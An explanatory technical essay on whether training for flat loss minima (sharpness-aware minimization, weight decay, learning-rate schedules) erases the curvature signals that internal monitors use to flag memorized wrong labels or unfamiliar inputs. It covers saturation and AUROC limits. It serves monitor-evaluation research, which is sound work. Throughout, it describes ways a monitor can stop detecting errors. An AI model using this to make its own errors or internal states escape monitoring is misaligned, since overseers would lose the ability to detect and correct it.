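# Does Training for Flat Minima Erase the Signals That Internal Monitors Depend On?

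## Loss curvature, flat minima and the training methods that produce them

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights until the loss, a measure of how badly the network's outputs fit the training data, is low. Many settings of the weights fit the data about equally well, but they differ in how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly. The loss barely rises around a flat minimum and climbs steeply around a sharp one. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed searching for flat minima in the 1990s. They reasoned that weights that need little precision describe a simpler model, which should do better on new data. Several training methods now produce flat minima, some on purpose and some as a side effect.

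Other researchers use curvature in internal monitors, which are detectors that flag unreliable behavior based on a model's loss geometry, gradients, activations or confidence. Some of these monitors use sharp curvature as a sign of a memorized wrong label or an unfamiliar input. Training that flattens the loss might remove this signal, depending on which curvature the training changes and which curvature the monitor measures.

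### The Hessian and its two summaries

A model with one weight w might have the loss L(w) = ½h(w − 3)². The minimum is at w = 3, where the loss is zero. The slope is h(w − 3), and the rate at which the slope changes is the second derivative, h, which is called the curvature of the loss in the weight. Moving the weight from 3 to 3.1 raises the loss by 0.5 when h = 100 and by 0.005 when h = 1.

The Hessian, H, of a model with n weights is the n × n matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Each eigenvector is a direction in the space of weights, and its eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss in that direction. Near a minimum, moving the weights by Δ raises the loss by about ½ΔᵀHΔ. Under this approximation, a move of length r raises the loss by at most ½r² times the top eigenvalue. If the direction is random, the average rise is ½r² times the Hessian trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues,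 divided by n. A training method can lower one of these two measures without changing the other. For example, a two-weight model with eigenvalues 100 and 1 has the same trace as one with eigenvalues 50.5 and 50.5, but nearly twice the top eigenvalue.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) lists three other meanings of "flat": the volume of the connected region around the minimum where the loss stays within some tolerance, the size of the Hessian (top eigenvalue or trace), and the highest loss inside a small ball around the minimum.

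The Hessian H of a model with a billion weights would have 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers compute its products with chosen vectors without forming the matrix itself. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, estimates the trace with Hutchinson's method, which averages vᵀHv over many random vectors v. Finding the top eigenvalue requires an iterative solver. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) report that these solvers can take hundreds of iterations and that fast attention code often lacks the second derivatives they require, which has kept most studies to models of around 10 million weights. They instead use a proxy called critical sharpness, which is 2 divided by the smallest learning rate at which the next training step would raise the loss.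 Computing it takes five or six forward passes. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) uses another proxy, based on perturbing the weights, and shows on a 14-million-weight model that it tracks the true top eigenvalue. Most claims about curvature in large language models rest on proxies like these.

### Curvature in the weights and curvature in the inputs

The loss on an example has a curvature in the weights and a curvature in the input. Suppose a model predicts wx for the input x, the target is y, and the loss is ½(wx − y)². The second derivative is x² with respect to the weight and w² with respect to the input. If w = 2, x = 10 and y = 20, the model fits the example perfectly, and the curvature is 100 in the weight and 4 in the input.

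Curvature in the weights describes how the loss on fixed data responds to changes in the network, while curvature in the inputs describes how the loss of a fixed network responds to changes in the data. The training methods below act on curvature in the weights, but a detector of strange images may well rely on curvature in the inputs, and no mathematical identity relates the two. Input-based measures also have the weakness that they depend on preprocessing. Dinh and colleagues note that standardizing or otherwise transforming the inputs before they enter the network changes how sensitive the output is to them.

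### One step of sharpness-aware minimization

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, by Foret, Kleiner and colleagues at Google (2020), introduced sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), the best-known method that targets flatness directly. Ordinary training minimizes the loss L(w), while SAM minimizes the highest value of L(w + ε) over all displacements ε of length at most ρ. A common default for ρ is 0.05. Near a minimum, that highest value is roughly L(w) plus ½ρ² times the top eigenvalue of the Hessian, so it is low only where both the loss and its curvature in the weights are low.

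*Practical Sharpness-Aware Minimization Cannot Converge All the Way to Optima* (Si and Yun, 2023) plots the behavior of SAM on a toy loss with two weights, f(u, v) = (uv − 1)². Every pair of weights whose product is 1 is a minimum, so the minima form a curved valley floor. We can illustrate the mechanics by starting at (2, 0.55), where the loss is 0.01, with ρ and the learning rate both set to 0.05.

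1. Compute the gradient at the current weights. It is (0.11, 0.40).
2. Rescale that gradient to length 0.05 and add it, moving uphill to about (2.013, 0.598). The loss there is about 0.042.
3. Compute the gradient at this uphill point. It is about (0.24, 0.82), twice as large as the gradient at the start.
4. Go back to (2, 0.55) and subtract 0.05 times the uphill gradient. The new weights are (1.9878, 0.5089).

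An ordinary gradient step from the same place would have given (1.9945, 0.5300). These small differences accumulate. In Si and Yun's plot, gradient descent stops at a nearby minimum, while SAM keeps moving along the valley floor towards (1, 1), the flattest minimum. The Hessian trace at any minimum of this function is 2(u² + v²), which is 8.5 at (2, 0.5) and 4 at (1, 1). Si and Yun also prove that SAM with a fixed radius ρ and randomly sampled data reaches only a neighborhood of an optimum, with a remaining error that scales with ρ². A network trained with SAM may therefore end up slightly away from the minimum.

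The exact gradient of the SAM objective contains second derivatives, but Foret and colleagues drop them, and people usually run SAM this way. Restoring those terms in a first experiment made performance worse, and they could not explain why. Each step still needs two gradients, which roughly doubles the computation. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, SAM reduced the test error of a wide residual network from 2.2% to 1.6%. In a separate run, the top Hessian eigenvalue at the end of training was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it.

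SAM lowers different summaries of the Hessian depending on how many examples share one uphill step. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites theory by Wen and colleagues that SAM reduces the trace with one example per step and the top eigenvalue with the whole dataset. Foret and colleagues found that small groups of examples gave better test accuracy than large ones. Practice therefore leans towards the version that flattens the loss around individual examples, which is also the most concerning version for monitors of individual examples.

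### The same function at a sharp minimum and a flat one

Moving from (2, 0.5) to (1, 1) changes the curvature but not what the model computes, because the product of the weights is 1 at both points.

Dinh and colleagues showed that this is a general problem. Many networks use the rectifier, a unit that passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying all the weights entering a layer of rectifiers by a positive number α and dividing the weights leaving it by α does not change the network's output for any input, but it does change the Hessian. Second derivatives within the first set of weights shrink by a factor of α², and those within the second set grow by α². With a suitable α, a minimum with a non-zero Hessian becomes an equivalent one whose top eigenvalue exceeds any chosen number, and the trace rises with it. In deep networks, the same rescaling can make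 many eigenvalues large at once. The first of the three definitions also fails, because the low-loss region around every minimum of such a network has infinite volume. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) concludes that a measure built only on the Hessian cannot explain performance on new data, since rescaling changes the measure but not the performance.

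The usual repair is to multiply curvature by the size of the weights. Adilova, Abourayya and colleagues (2023), in *FAM*, use a measure called relative flatness, whose simple version is the squared norm of one layer's weights times the Hessian trace for that layer. Scale the layer by α and the squared norm grows by α² while the trace shrinks by α², so the product stays put. In the toy example the counterpart is u² times the curvature along u:

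| Weights (u, v) | Product uv | Hessian trace | u² × curvature along u |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| (2, 0.5) | 1 | 8.5 | 2 |
| (4, 0.25) | 1 | 32.1 | 2 |

It is harder to make a flatness measure invariant to rescaling individual neurons by different factors than to rescaling whole layers. The full version of relative flatness sums terms over pairs of neurons, and *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) proves that it stays the same even when each neuron in the layer is rescaled by its own factor. However, *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) calls the general problem unsolved, because neuron-wise rescaling can still change existing metrics. ASAM, a version of SAM, adapts the perturbation to the scale of the weights. Adilova and colleagues accept that it is invariant to rescaling but object that no theory connects it to generalization.

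Rescaling is not a problem for a monitor tuned to one fixed network, because nobody rescales that network afterward. It matters when someone compares a network trained with SAM to one trained without it and interprets a lower trace as a loss of signal. Part of the drop may come from rescaling that leaves the network's function unchanged. Rescaling cannot explain the entire drop in the experiments of Foret and colleagues, because their SAM networks made fewer test errors and so were different functions, but a raw eigenvalue does not show how much of the drop is due to rescaling.

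### A few epochs at the end

SAM does most of its flattening late. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training*, trained image classifiers with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, and switched to SAM at various points. They fixed the total number of epochs (passes through the data), the starting weights and the batch order, so runs were identical until the switch. For a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, using SAM for only the last one to five epochs gave a test error comparable to using it throughout. The top Hessian eigenvalue also fell abruptly once the run included any SAM at the end. When they instead used SAM for the first 80% of training and SGD for the rest, test error and curvature were both substantially higher than with SAM throughout.

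Their explanation depends on which minima an optimizer can stay in. SGD can remain only at minima that satisfy S ≤ B/(η²γ), where S is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the Hessian, B is the batch size, η is the learning rate, and γ is a constant that measures how strongly the randomness of the batches lines up with the curvature. In earlier experiments, SGD ended up close to that limit. SAM has a stricter condition, S(1 + ρ²γS/B) ≤ B/(η²γ), so a minimum at the SGD limit violates it. After the switch to SAM, the loss grows exponentially and the weights leave the minimum. They stay in the same valley because its upper slopes are less curved, and then settle at a flatter point on the floor. Zhou and colleagues found no ridge of high loss along a straight line between the SGD and SAM solutions. The theory assumes a squared-error loss and a simplified SAM step, and it does not explain why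 early SAM achieves so little.

A developer can therefore flatten a network that someone else trained in the ordinary way, using little extra compute after that training. A final stage of ordinary training can also undo earlier flattening, so a developer's use of SAM early in training is little evidence of the finished model's curvature.

### Weight averaging, weight decay and the learning rate

With weight averaging, the developer trains the model as usual but keeps an average of the weights from many steps late in training. The weights move back and forth across a valley in the loss during those steps, so their average tends to lie nearer the middle, where the loss rises slowly in more directions. Foret and colleagues credit Izmailov and colleagues (2018) with showing that averaging during training can give flatter minima that also generalize better.

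Weight decay adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights, so each step shrinks them slightly. In the toy valley, the trace is 2(u² + v²) and the penalty is proportional to u² + v², so the points on the valley floor with the smallest weights are also the flattest. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026), a study of the learned scale factors in language models, derives a Hessian of the same form for a weight multiplied by a scale.

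In real networks, weight decay can sharpen some layers in raw terms while it flattens others. When a normalization layer follows a weight matrix, the output does not depend on the matrix's overall size, so halving the matrix quadruples the curvature in its weights. Dinh and colleagues describe this invariance for a scheme called weight normalization. The penalty's own curvature also adds a constant to every eigenvalue of the penalized loss. *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (2026) excludes this constant by measuring the top eigenvalue on the loss without the penalty.

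The learning rate limits how sharp a minimum gradient descent can settle in. On the one-weight loss from the start of this section, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh. With η = 0.03, a curvature of h = 1 gives a factor of 0.97, and the weight moves slowly towards 3. Raising h to 100 gives a factor of −2, so each step doubles the distance. Gradient descent can settle only where the curvature is below 2/η. In practice, the top eigenvalue often rises during training to about that value and then stays near it, a pattern called the "edge of stability". Kalra and colleagues show that weight decay of strength γ changes the limit for gradient descent to 2/η − γ. With η = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, the limit is 199.9 instead of 200, so any large effect of weight decay on flatness must come from something other than this change.

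Lowering the learning rate, as nearly every training schedule does towards the end, therefore lets the curvature rise. Kalra and colleagues tracked critical sharpness across the public checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion weights. It dropped quickly at the beginning, then rose through the rest of pretraining on 4 trillion tokens (word pieces) and a further stage of 50 billion. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, report the opposite trend, from sharp to flat, in models of 93 and 170 million weights. The schedules probably explain much of the conflict, since the smaller models kept a constant learning rate after warmup, and both teams saw the early drop. Later in the smaller models' training, runs with small batches ended up in wider basins than runs with large ones, which fits the idea that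 noisier gradients push the weights out of narrow basins.

### Training recipes for large language models

Weight decay is the only one of these methods in everyday use. Watts and colleagues describe the standard recipe for OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and LLaMA-3 as AdamW with a learning rate that falls along a cosine curve. AdamW adapts the step size to each weight and applies weight decay separately. A decay strength of 0.1 is common, and *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) uses it for every model in its experiments.

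The main change in 2025 and 2026 has been the spread of Muon, an optimizer that distributes the update to each hidden weight matrix evenly over that matrix's directions. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Zhipu AI adopted it for GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, and DeepSeek for DeepSeek-V4. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) chose a mixture of AdamW and Muon with weight decay for a Portuguese model after a pilot run of about 25 billion tokens. Developers choose Muon for its speed, not to find flat minima. Some newer variants, including the one in *MuonGS* (2026), control the size of the weights without weight decay, so they have no decay coefficient to tune.

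*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that stronger weight decay makes pretrained models gain more from later fine-tuning, even when they look worse before it, and reduces overfitting on the training data. These findings concern behavior and representations, and they don't establish how much of the effect comes from changes in curvature.

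SAM is still mostly a research method for language models, in large part because using it throughout training doubles the computation. In the most ambitious test, Watts and colleagues pretrained models of 20 to 150 million weights with SAM, then applied it to a 1-billion-weight OLMo-2 checkpoint for 50 billion tokens. The SAM version of OLMo-2 scored 42.9 on a suite of standard tests, and the ordinary version scored 43.2. The SAM version lost 31% less of its earlier ability than the ordinary one after fine-tuning on mathematics problems, and 40% less after compression to 4 bits per weight, but it had no such advantage after fine-tuning on a music dataset. In the small models, using SAM only while the learning rate fell added about 10% to the computation. Higher peak learning rates and a shorter final decay gave similar protection, and developers could make either change without noticing that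 it affects flatness.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adapts SAM to training on human preferences, and *Sparse Layer Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) adapts it to fine-tuning. *Extra-Merge* (2026) belongs to a line of work on averaging that merges checkpoints saved during pretraining. None of the production recipes above includes SAM, so the relevant flattening in the language models people use today comes from weight decay and learning-rate schedules. SAM is still the better experiment because it is a stronger and cleaner intervention.

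### Monitors, markers and two scores

Every internal monitor uses a marker, a measurable quantity that helps it tell bad cases from ordinary ones. The marker might be the curvature of the loss around one training example, the size of a gradient, a pattern in the activations, or the model's stated confidence. A common measure of how well a marker works is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. If three mislabeled examples score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and three correct ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the mislabeled example scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing all six by a thousand would leave it at 0.89.

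Grading a monitor of memorization also requires a standard for what the model has memorized. A training example's memorization score is how much less likely a network is to predict the example's label when that example is left out of training. If networks trained on a photograph of a cat labeled "truck" answer "truck" 95% of the time, and networks trained without it do so 2% of the time, the score is 0.93. A typical, correctly labeled photograph of a cat scores near zero, because the network learns the same answer from the other cats. Computing the score requires training many networks with and without each example, which is much of the reason researchers want a marker they can compute from a single trained network.

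## What it would mean for a signal to be erased

The worry that flat minima defeat curvature-based monitors rests on four premises. Take a developer who trains a network on data with some wrong labels and runs a monitor that flags training examples with high curvature. Flattening would hide the memorized errors from this monitor if all of the following are true:

1. Bad cases have distinctive curvature.
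2. Flattening methods lower curvature.
3. They lower it most where the bad cases stand out, which closes the gap between bad cases and ordinary ones.
4. The bad behavior survives, so the network still reproduces the wrong labels.

So the errors remain, but the monitor can no longer detect them. The same argument applies to monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers instead of wrong labels.

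All four premises have to be about the same kind of curvature and the same network. A finding that strange images have high curvature in the inputs can't be combined with a finding that SAM lowers curvature in the weights. Most published experiments test only one or two of the premises, so a case for erasure usually combines results from different models, and it is weakest where it assumes that a result from one model holds for another.

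### Evidence that would refute each premise

If bad and ordinary cases already overlap in curvature in a network that was not trained for flatness, there is no signal to erase. Curvature has to separate individual cases, because the averages can differ even when many cases overlap. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) supports the premise that a signal exists, both on average and for individual images. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the top eigenvalue of the Hessian was 203 on familiar images and 3,417 on very different ones, and the Hessian traces of individual images shifted in the same direction.

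The evidence is more mixed for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, measured the loss's curvature with respect to the inputs. Average curvature over the training images rose with the share of generated images that copied them. When copying began, the copied images also had higher curvature than the others. But once a model reproduced every image in a small set of faces, a face's curvature did not predict how often the model copied it. A monitor built on this marker could therefore detect that a model is memorizing but fail to show which images it copies most often.

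We can test whether a flattening method lowers curvature by measuring curvature with and without it, and weight decay sometimes fails this test. In *Flatness is a False Friend*, Granziol (2020) trained logistic regression, a network with no hidden layers, on images of handwritten digits. The top eigenvalue was 12.26 without weight decay, 14.17 with a decay strength of 0.0001, and 15.84 with 0.0005, while validation accuracy improved from 93.5% to 94.1%. The penalty adds some curvature of its own, but thousands of times too little to explain the rise. Granziol also found that curvature rose with weight decay in several deeper networks. Smaller weights meant a flatter minimum in the previous section's toy valley, but that example used a squared-error loss. The cross-entropy loss, which classifiers and language models use, can reverse the effect.

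The premise that flattening reduces curvature most on the bad cases is the least tested. It is plausible because SAM takes its trial step in the steepest uphill direction, so if a few memorized errors cause the steepness, SAM should act mostly on them. Testing it requires measuring curvature separately for bad and ordinary cases, in both a flattened network and a normally trained one. The premise is false if the curvature of the bad cases falls by the same proportion as that of the ordinary cases, or by less. Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) report in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* that SAM cut the top eigenvalue of a 24-million-weight language model from 10.61 to 2.71 and its Hessian trace by 32%. Because these figures cover the whole dataset, they would fit either an equal proportional drop on every piece of text or a drop concentrated on rare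 or corrupted text.

We can tell whether the bad behavior survives by counting errors in the flattened network. In *Understanding SAM's Robustness to Noisy Labels through Gradient Down-weighting*, Luong, Nguyen and Tran (2024) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with 50% label noise. They compared the SAM gradient with the ordinary one, weight by weight, and found that SAM shrank 35–45% of the entries. The shrunken entries pointed in much the same direction as the gradient from the wrong labels. When Luong and colleagues restored the ordinary values for just those entries, the network learned nearly 80% of the wrong labels by the end of training, compared with about 30% under unmodified SAM.

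That is good evidence that SAM prevents many memorized errors, but it doesn't show that flatness does. Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024), in *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, point out that SAM's accuracy on noisy data peaks in the middle of training, long before the loss converges. They attribute the benefit to the path SAM takes through training, not to the flatness of the minimum it reaches. Memorized errors therefore have to be counted in the finished network. A developer who keeps training past the peak can get a flat network that has memorized more errors, and one who applies SAM only in the last few epochs starts from a network that may have memorized them already.

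### Level and ranking

Even if flattening affects the bad cases most, the monitor may still be able to distinguish them from the clean ones. Suppose that clean points have a curvature of 1, memorized points have a curvature of 10, and the monitor raises an alarm above 5. The table shows three ways flattening might change these scores.

| Network | Clean points | Memorized points | AUROC | Memorized points above 5 |
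|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before flattening | 1 | 10 | 1 | all |
| All scores multiplied by 0.3 | 0.3 | 3 | 1 | none |
| Memorized points fall more | 0.8 | 2 | 1 | none |
| Memorized points fall into the clean range | 0.5 to 1.5, evenly spread | 1 | 0.5 | none |

The alarm never fires in any of the flattened networks. In the first two, however, every memorized point still scores above every clean one, so only the level of the scores has changed. Moving the threshold from 5 to 1 makes the monitor perfect again. In the last network, a memorized point is as likely to score below a clean point as above it. A threshold of 0.9 would catch all the memorized points, along with 60% of the clean ones. (A rule that flagged only scores very close to 1 would still work here, but only because the example gives every memorized point exactly the same curvature. If the memorized points had the same spread as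 the clean ones, no rule based on curvature could separate them.)

In the third row, memorized points lose 80% of their curvature and clean points lose 20%, as expected under the erasure argument, yet detection is as good as before. To erase the signal, flattening has to narrow the gap so much that the two groups overlap.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot reveal a drop in their overall level. Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023), in *The curious case of the test set AUROC*, warn that a threshold chosen on one set of scores can be badly wrong for another even when the AUROC is equally good on both. *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives an example from robot-control models edited to forget some of their training data. Two edited models had losses on the forgotten data of 0.84 and 1.59 times the level expected from retraining,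 but a rank-based audit could not distinguish either from a retrained model. A developer who tracks only the AUROC of a curvature monitor could likewise miss that its alarm has stopped working.

A loss of level is easy to repair, because the developer can set the threshold from ordinary cases alone. For example, *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) sets the alarm for another robot-control model at the 95th percentile of its scores on a clean run. If someone recomputed that percentile after each round of training, the monitor would still work after the changes in the second and third rows. In the last row, however, the 95th percentile of the clean scores is 1.45, and the memorized points stay below it. *proxymate* (2026) notes that no strictly increasing adjustment can restore a lost ranking, so the only remedy is to replace the score.

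### Four possible outcomes

What flattening does to a monitor depends on what happens to the error and what happens to the marker.

The error and its marker may disappear together. The monitor then raises fewer alarms because there are fewer errors to find, which does no harm. Many of the wrong labels that SAM never learned in Luong and colleagues' experiment may be examples of this.

In harmful erasure, the error stays but the marker vanishes. This is the only one of the four outcomes that would prove the argument right. Demonstrating it requires showing that the flattened network still makes the error, and that a marker that ranked such errors well in an ordinary network no longer does so in the flattened one.

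The marker may also move to another quantity. A monitor that reads the old quantity then fails, but the information is still in the network and a different monitor could use it. For a developer this is a nuisance, and it is dangerous until someone notices that the old monitor has stopped working. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) show in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* how a signal can be present in one measurement and absent from a closely related one, although their experiment did not involve flattening. They trained an image classifier with 10% wrong labels and computed its Fisher information, a matrix closely related to the Hessian that measures how sensitive the network's predictions are to its weights. They then discarded the parts of the weights that lay outside the most sensitive directions. When they computed the matrix from correctly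 labeled examples, this removed much of the memorization and kept the ability to classify images. When they computed it from a sample of all the training data and applied it across the whole network, the method no longer separated memorization from that ability.

Finally, the marker may grow stronger. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) argues that this happens to confidence. At a flat minimum, small changes to the weights seldom flip a correct answer, which suggests that the network gives correct answers by a wide margin. Wrong answers should be closer to the boundary between classes and have low confidence. If so, flattening would make mistakes easier to detect from the network's stated confidence.

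One network can show several of these outcomes at once, and a careless count can make the harmless one look like harmful erasure. Suppose a dataset has 100 wrong labels, of which an ordinary network memorizes 80 and a flattened one memorizes 30. In both networks, memorized wrong labels have a curvature of 10, while clean points and unlearned wrong labels have a curvature of 1. The usual formula for AUROC, which *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) writes out, counts a tie as half a success. If the evaluator treats all 100 wrong labels as bad cases, the AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90 for the ordinary network and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 for the flattened one. An evaluation has to grade the monitor on the errors that remain, because the AUROC is 1 for both networks when only memorized wrong labels count as bad cases.

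### Saturation: how a confident error comes to look flat

Saturation can also remove almost all of the loss's curvature without any flattening method. It occurs when predicted probabilities are very close to 0 or 1.

Consider a model that chooses between two classes, A and B. It computes one number z, called the logit, and gives class A the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Let y be 1 if the label is A and 0 if it is B. The cross-entropy loss is

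L = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p).

The derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). Substituting this into the derivative of the loss gives

dL/dz = −y(1 − p) + (1 − y)p = p − y.

Because y is a constant, differentiating again leaves only the derivative of p:

d²L/dz² = p(1 − p).

The curvature in the logit does not depend on which label is true. It is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25, and falls to 0.0099 at p = 0.99 and 0.000999 at p = 0.999. If the model gives A a probability of 0.999 and the right answer is B, the loss is high and its slope is 0.999, but the slope hardly changes when the logit moves a little. A monitor of the loss or its gradient would react to this error if it had the right label. A monitor of curvature in the logit would measure a value about 250 times smaller than for a coin-flip guess.

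The same holds with more classes. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) gives the general matrix of second derivatives as diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the list of predicted probabilities, so the matrix does not contain the label. Its trace is the sum of p(1 − p) over the classes. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) notes that for C classes this sum is (C − 1)/C when the model gives every class the same probability, and shrinks as the model becomes confident. With ten classes, it falls from 0.9 to about 0.02 when one class reaches a probability of 0.99.

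Most monitors of loss geometry use curvature in the weights, where the label can come back. For a single weight w, the chain rule gives

d²L/dw² = p(1 − p)(dz/dw)² + (p − y)(d²z/dw²).

The first term multiplies the curvature in the logit by how strongly the weight moves the logit. The second depends on the label through p − y. Both terms are small when the model is confident and agrees with the label. *Beyond Quadratic Loss* (Tang, Chen and Liu, 2026) proves a version of this for whole networks, in which the Hessian of the loss shrinks to zero as every prediction approaches its training label, provided that the derivatives of the logits stay bounded. If the model is confident but disagrees with the label, p − y is close to 1 or −1, so the second term can remain large.

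Whether a confident error looks flat in the weights therefore depends on the label used to compute the loss. A memorized error looks flat because it matches its training label, which is itself wrong. A new question has no label, and if a monitor uses the model's own wrong answer as the label, the error will again look flat. A monitor can rely on the second term only if it already has the correct label.

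Saturation can hide or exaggerate a real difference between cases. Suppose the second term is zero, and (dz/dw)² is 1 for a clean example and 10 for a memorized one.

| Confidence on the clean example | Confidence on the memorized example | Clean curvature | Memorized curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.099 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.000999 | 0.099 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.0099 | 0.00999 |
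| 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.0099 | 0.0010 |

At equal confidence, the memorized example has ten times the curvature of the clean one. If the model is surer of the clean example, as one might expect while it is still learning the wrong labels, the ratio rises to 99. The extra factor of about ten comes from confidence, which a monitor can read from the output without computing a Hessian. If the model becomes increasingly sure of the memorized example relative to the clean one, the difference in curvature disappears and then reverses. A reversed marker has an AUROC below 0.5 and still carries information, but a monitor that flags high scores will flag the wrong examples.

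Saturation also explains Granziol's result on weight decay. Without weight decay, the weights grow, which makes the logits grow and the curvature of the loss shrink. Weight decay keeps the logits smaller, so the network is less saturated and the loss is more curved, even though the network classifies new images better.

Flattening methods can also lower curvature this way. Singh and colleagues split SAM's effect on sharpness into a part that acts through the logits and a part that changes how the network's function depends on its weights. The two parts were roughly balanced in image classifiers, but the logit part dominated in language models. Making predictions more extreme reduces the logit part whether the predictions are right or wrong, so they call the resulting flatness spurious. In their 24-million-weight language model, SAM gave the lowest top eigenvalue of any method they tried but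 a slightly worse validation loss than ordinary training (3.71 against 3.69). SAM could hide errors through this mechanism, but they did not show that it does, because they did not measure curvature separately for correct and incorrect predictions.

Flatness measures that are unaffected by rescaling do not solve this problem. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) examines a final-layer version of relative flatness and warns that a change in confidence alone can alter it. The formula contains the factor 1 − ‖p‖², which for two classes is 2p(1 − p), so this factor also approaches zero as the model becomes more confident.

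Label smoothing is one training choice that limits saturation. It replaces the target probability of 1 with a lower one, such as 0.9, and *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) shows that the top eigenvalue then settles at a positive value instead of tending to zero. In the two-class model, the curvature in the logit would settle at 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, about 90 times its value at p = 0.999. Monitors can also correct for saturation, for instance by normalizing the network's internal features before computing curvature, as Park and colleagues do. A comparison between a flattened network and an ordinary one should at least match the two for confidence, or report how much of the drop in curvature the factor p(1 − p) explains.

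A saturated minimum may also be flat only over a very short distance. Tang and colleagues took six small networks shortly before their training loss spiked and plotted the loss along the direction of the optimizer's next step. Each plot showed a narrow flat region with a steep rise around it, and a typical training step could be long enough to reach the rise. The Hessian describes only the flat region, so a monitor that moved the weights a small but finite distance and measured the increase in loss might still detect differences that the Hessian no longer shows.

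## Curvature around single training examples as a marker of memorized errors

The clearest evidence that memorized errors have distinctive curvature comes from image classifiers. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2024) scored every training image by how sharply the loss curves when its pixels change slightly, and mislabeled images tended to score highest. Flattening methods act on the weights, so they could weaken this marker only if flattening the loss with respect to the weights also flattens it with respect to the inputs.

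### Curvature from gradient differences

The Hessian with respect to the input has one row and one column per pixel value, which makes 3,072 of each for a small color photograph. Garg and colleagues avoid computing it. They nudge the image in a random direction and measure how much the gradient of the loss changes. The score of an image x is

Curv(x) = (1/nT) Σₜ Σᵢ ‖∇ₓLₜ(x + hvᵢ) − ∇ₓLₜ(x)‖²,

where Lₜ is the loss at epoch t, T is the number of epochs, and each of the n vectors vᵢ consists of randomly chosen +1s and −1s. They used n = 10 and h = 0.001 on pixel values between 0 and 1, and other settings gave almost the same results.

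For small h, the gradient changes by about hHv, where H is the input Hessian. The squared length of Hv, averaged over random v, is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H. Suppose an image has two pixels, with curvature 3 along the first and 1 along the second. Nudging the image along v = (1, −1) changes the gradient by h(3, −1), whose squared length is h²(3² + 1²) = 10h². Squaring stops positive and negative curvature from cancelling. Curvatures of 3 and −3 would give a Hessian trace of zero, but their squares add up to 18.

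Each nudge requires another gradient calculation. On a GTX 1080 Ti, an old gaming card, a batch of 128 images took about 1.0 seconds with the curvature calculation and 0.1 seconds without it. Garg and colleagues compared curvature with the memorization scores that Feldman and Zhang published in 2020 after training thousands of networks. Calculating curvature still takes around a thousand times less compute than producing those scores.

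### Why the score needs the whole training run

Garg and colleagues trained an 18-layer network (ResNet18) on 50,000 small photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100). The average curvature around the training images rose until about epoch 20, when the network began to overfit, and then fell for the rest of training.

They reproduced this rise and fall in a toy problem with 15 points in each of two classes and noise in 30% of the data. In the early epochs, the network moved its decision boundary to get every point on the correct side, and the loss was very sensitive to the inputs. Later, the boundary hardly moved, but the network kept pushing the logits further apart because greater confidence always lowers the cross-entropy loss. Small changes to a point then had little effect on the prediction or the gradient.

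This is saturation, and the previous section's formula for curvature in a weight w also holds for an input x. A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function. Within a piece, d²z/dx² is zero, which leaves only the term p(1 − p)(dz/dx)², and this vanishes as the model becomes certain. Changing the input enough to cross into another piece adds some curvature back. Otherwise, the loss around an example with a thoroughly memorized wrong label looks as flat as the loss around a correctly labeled one.

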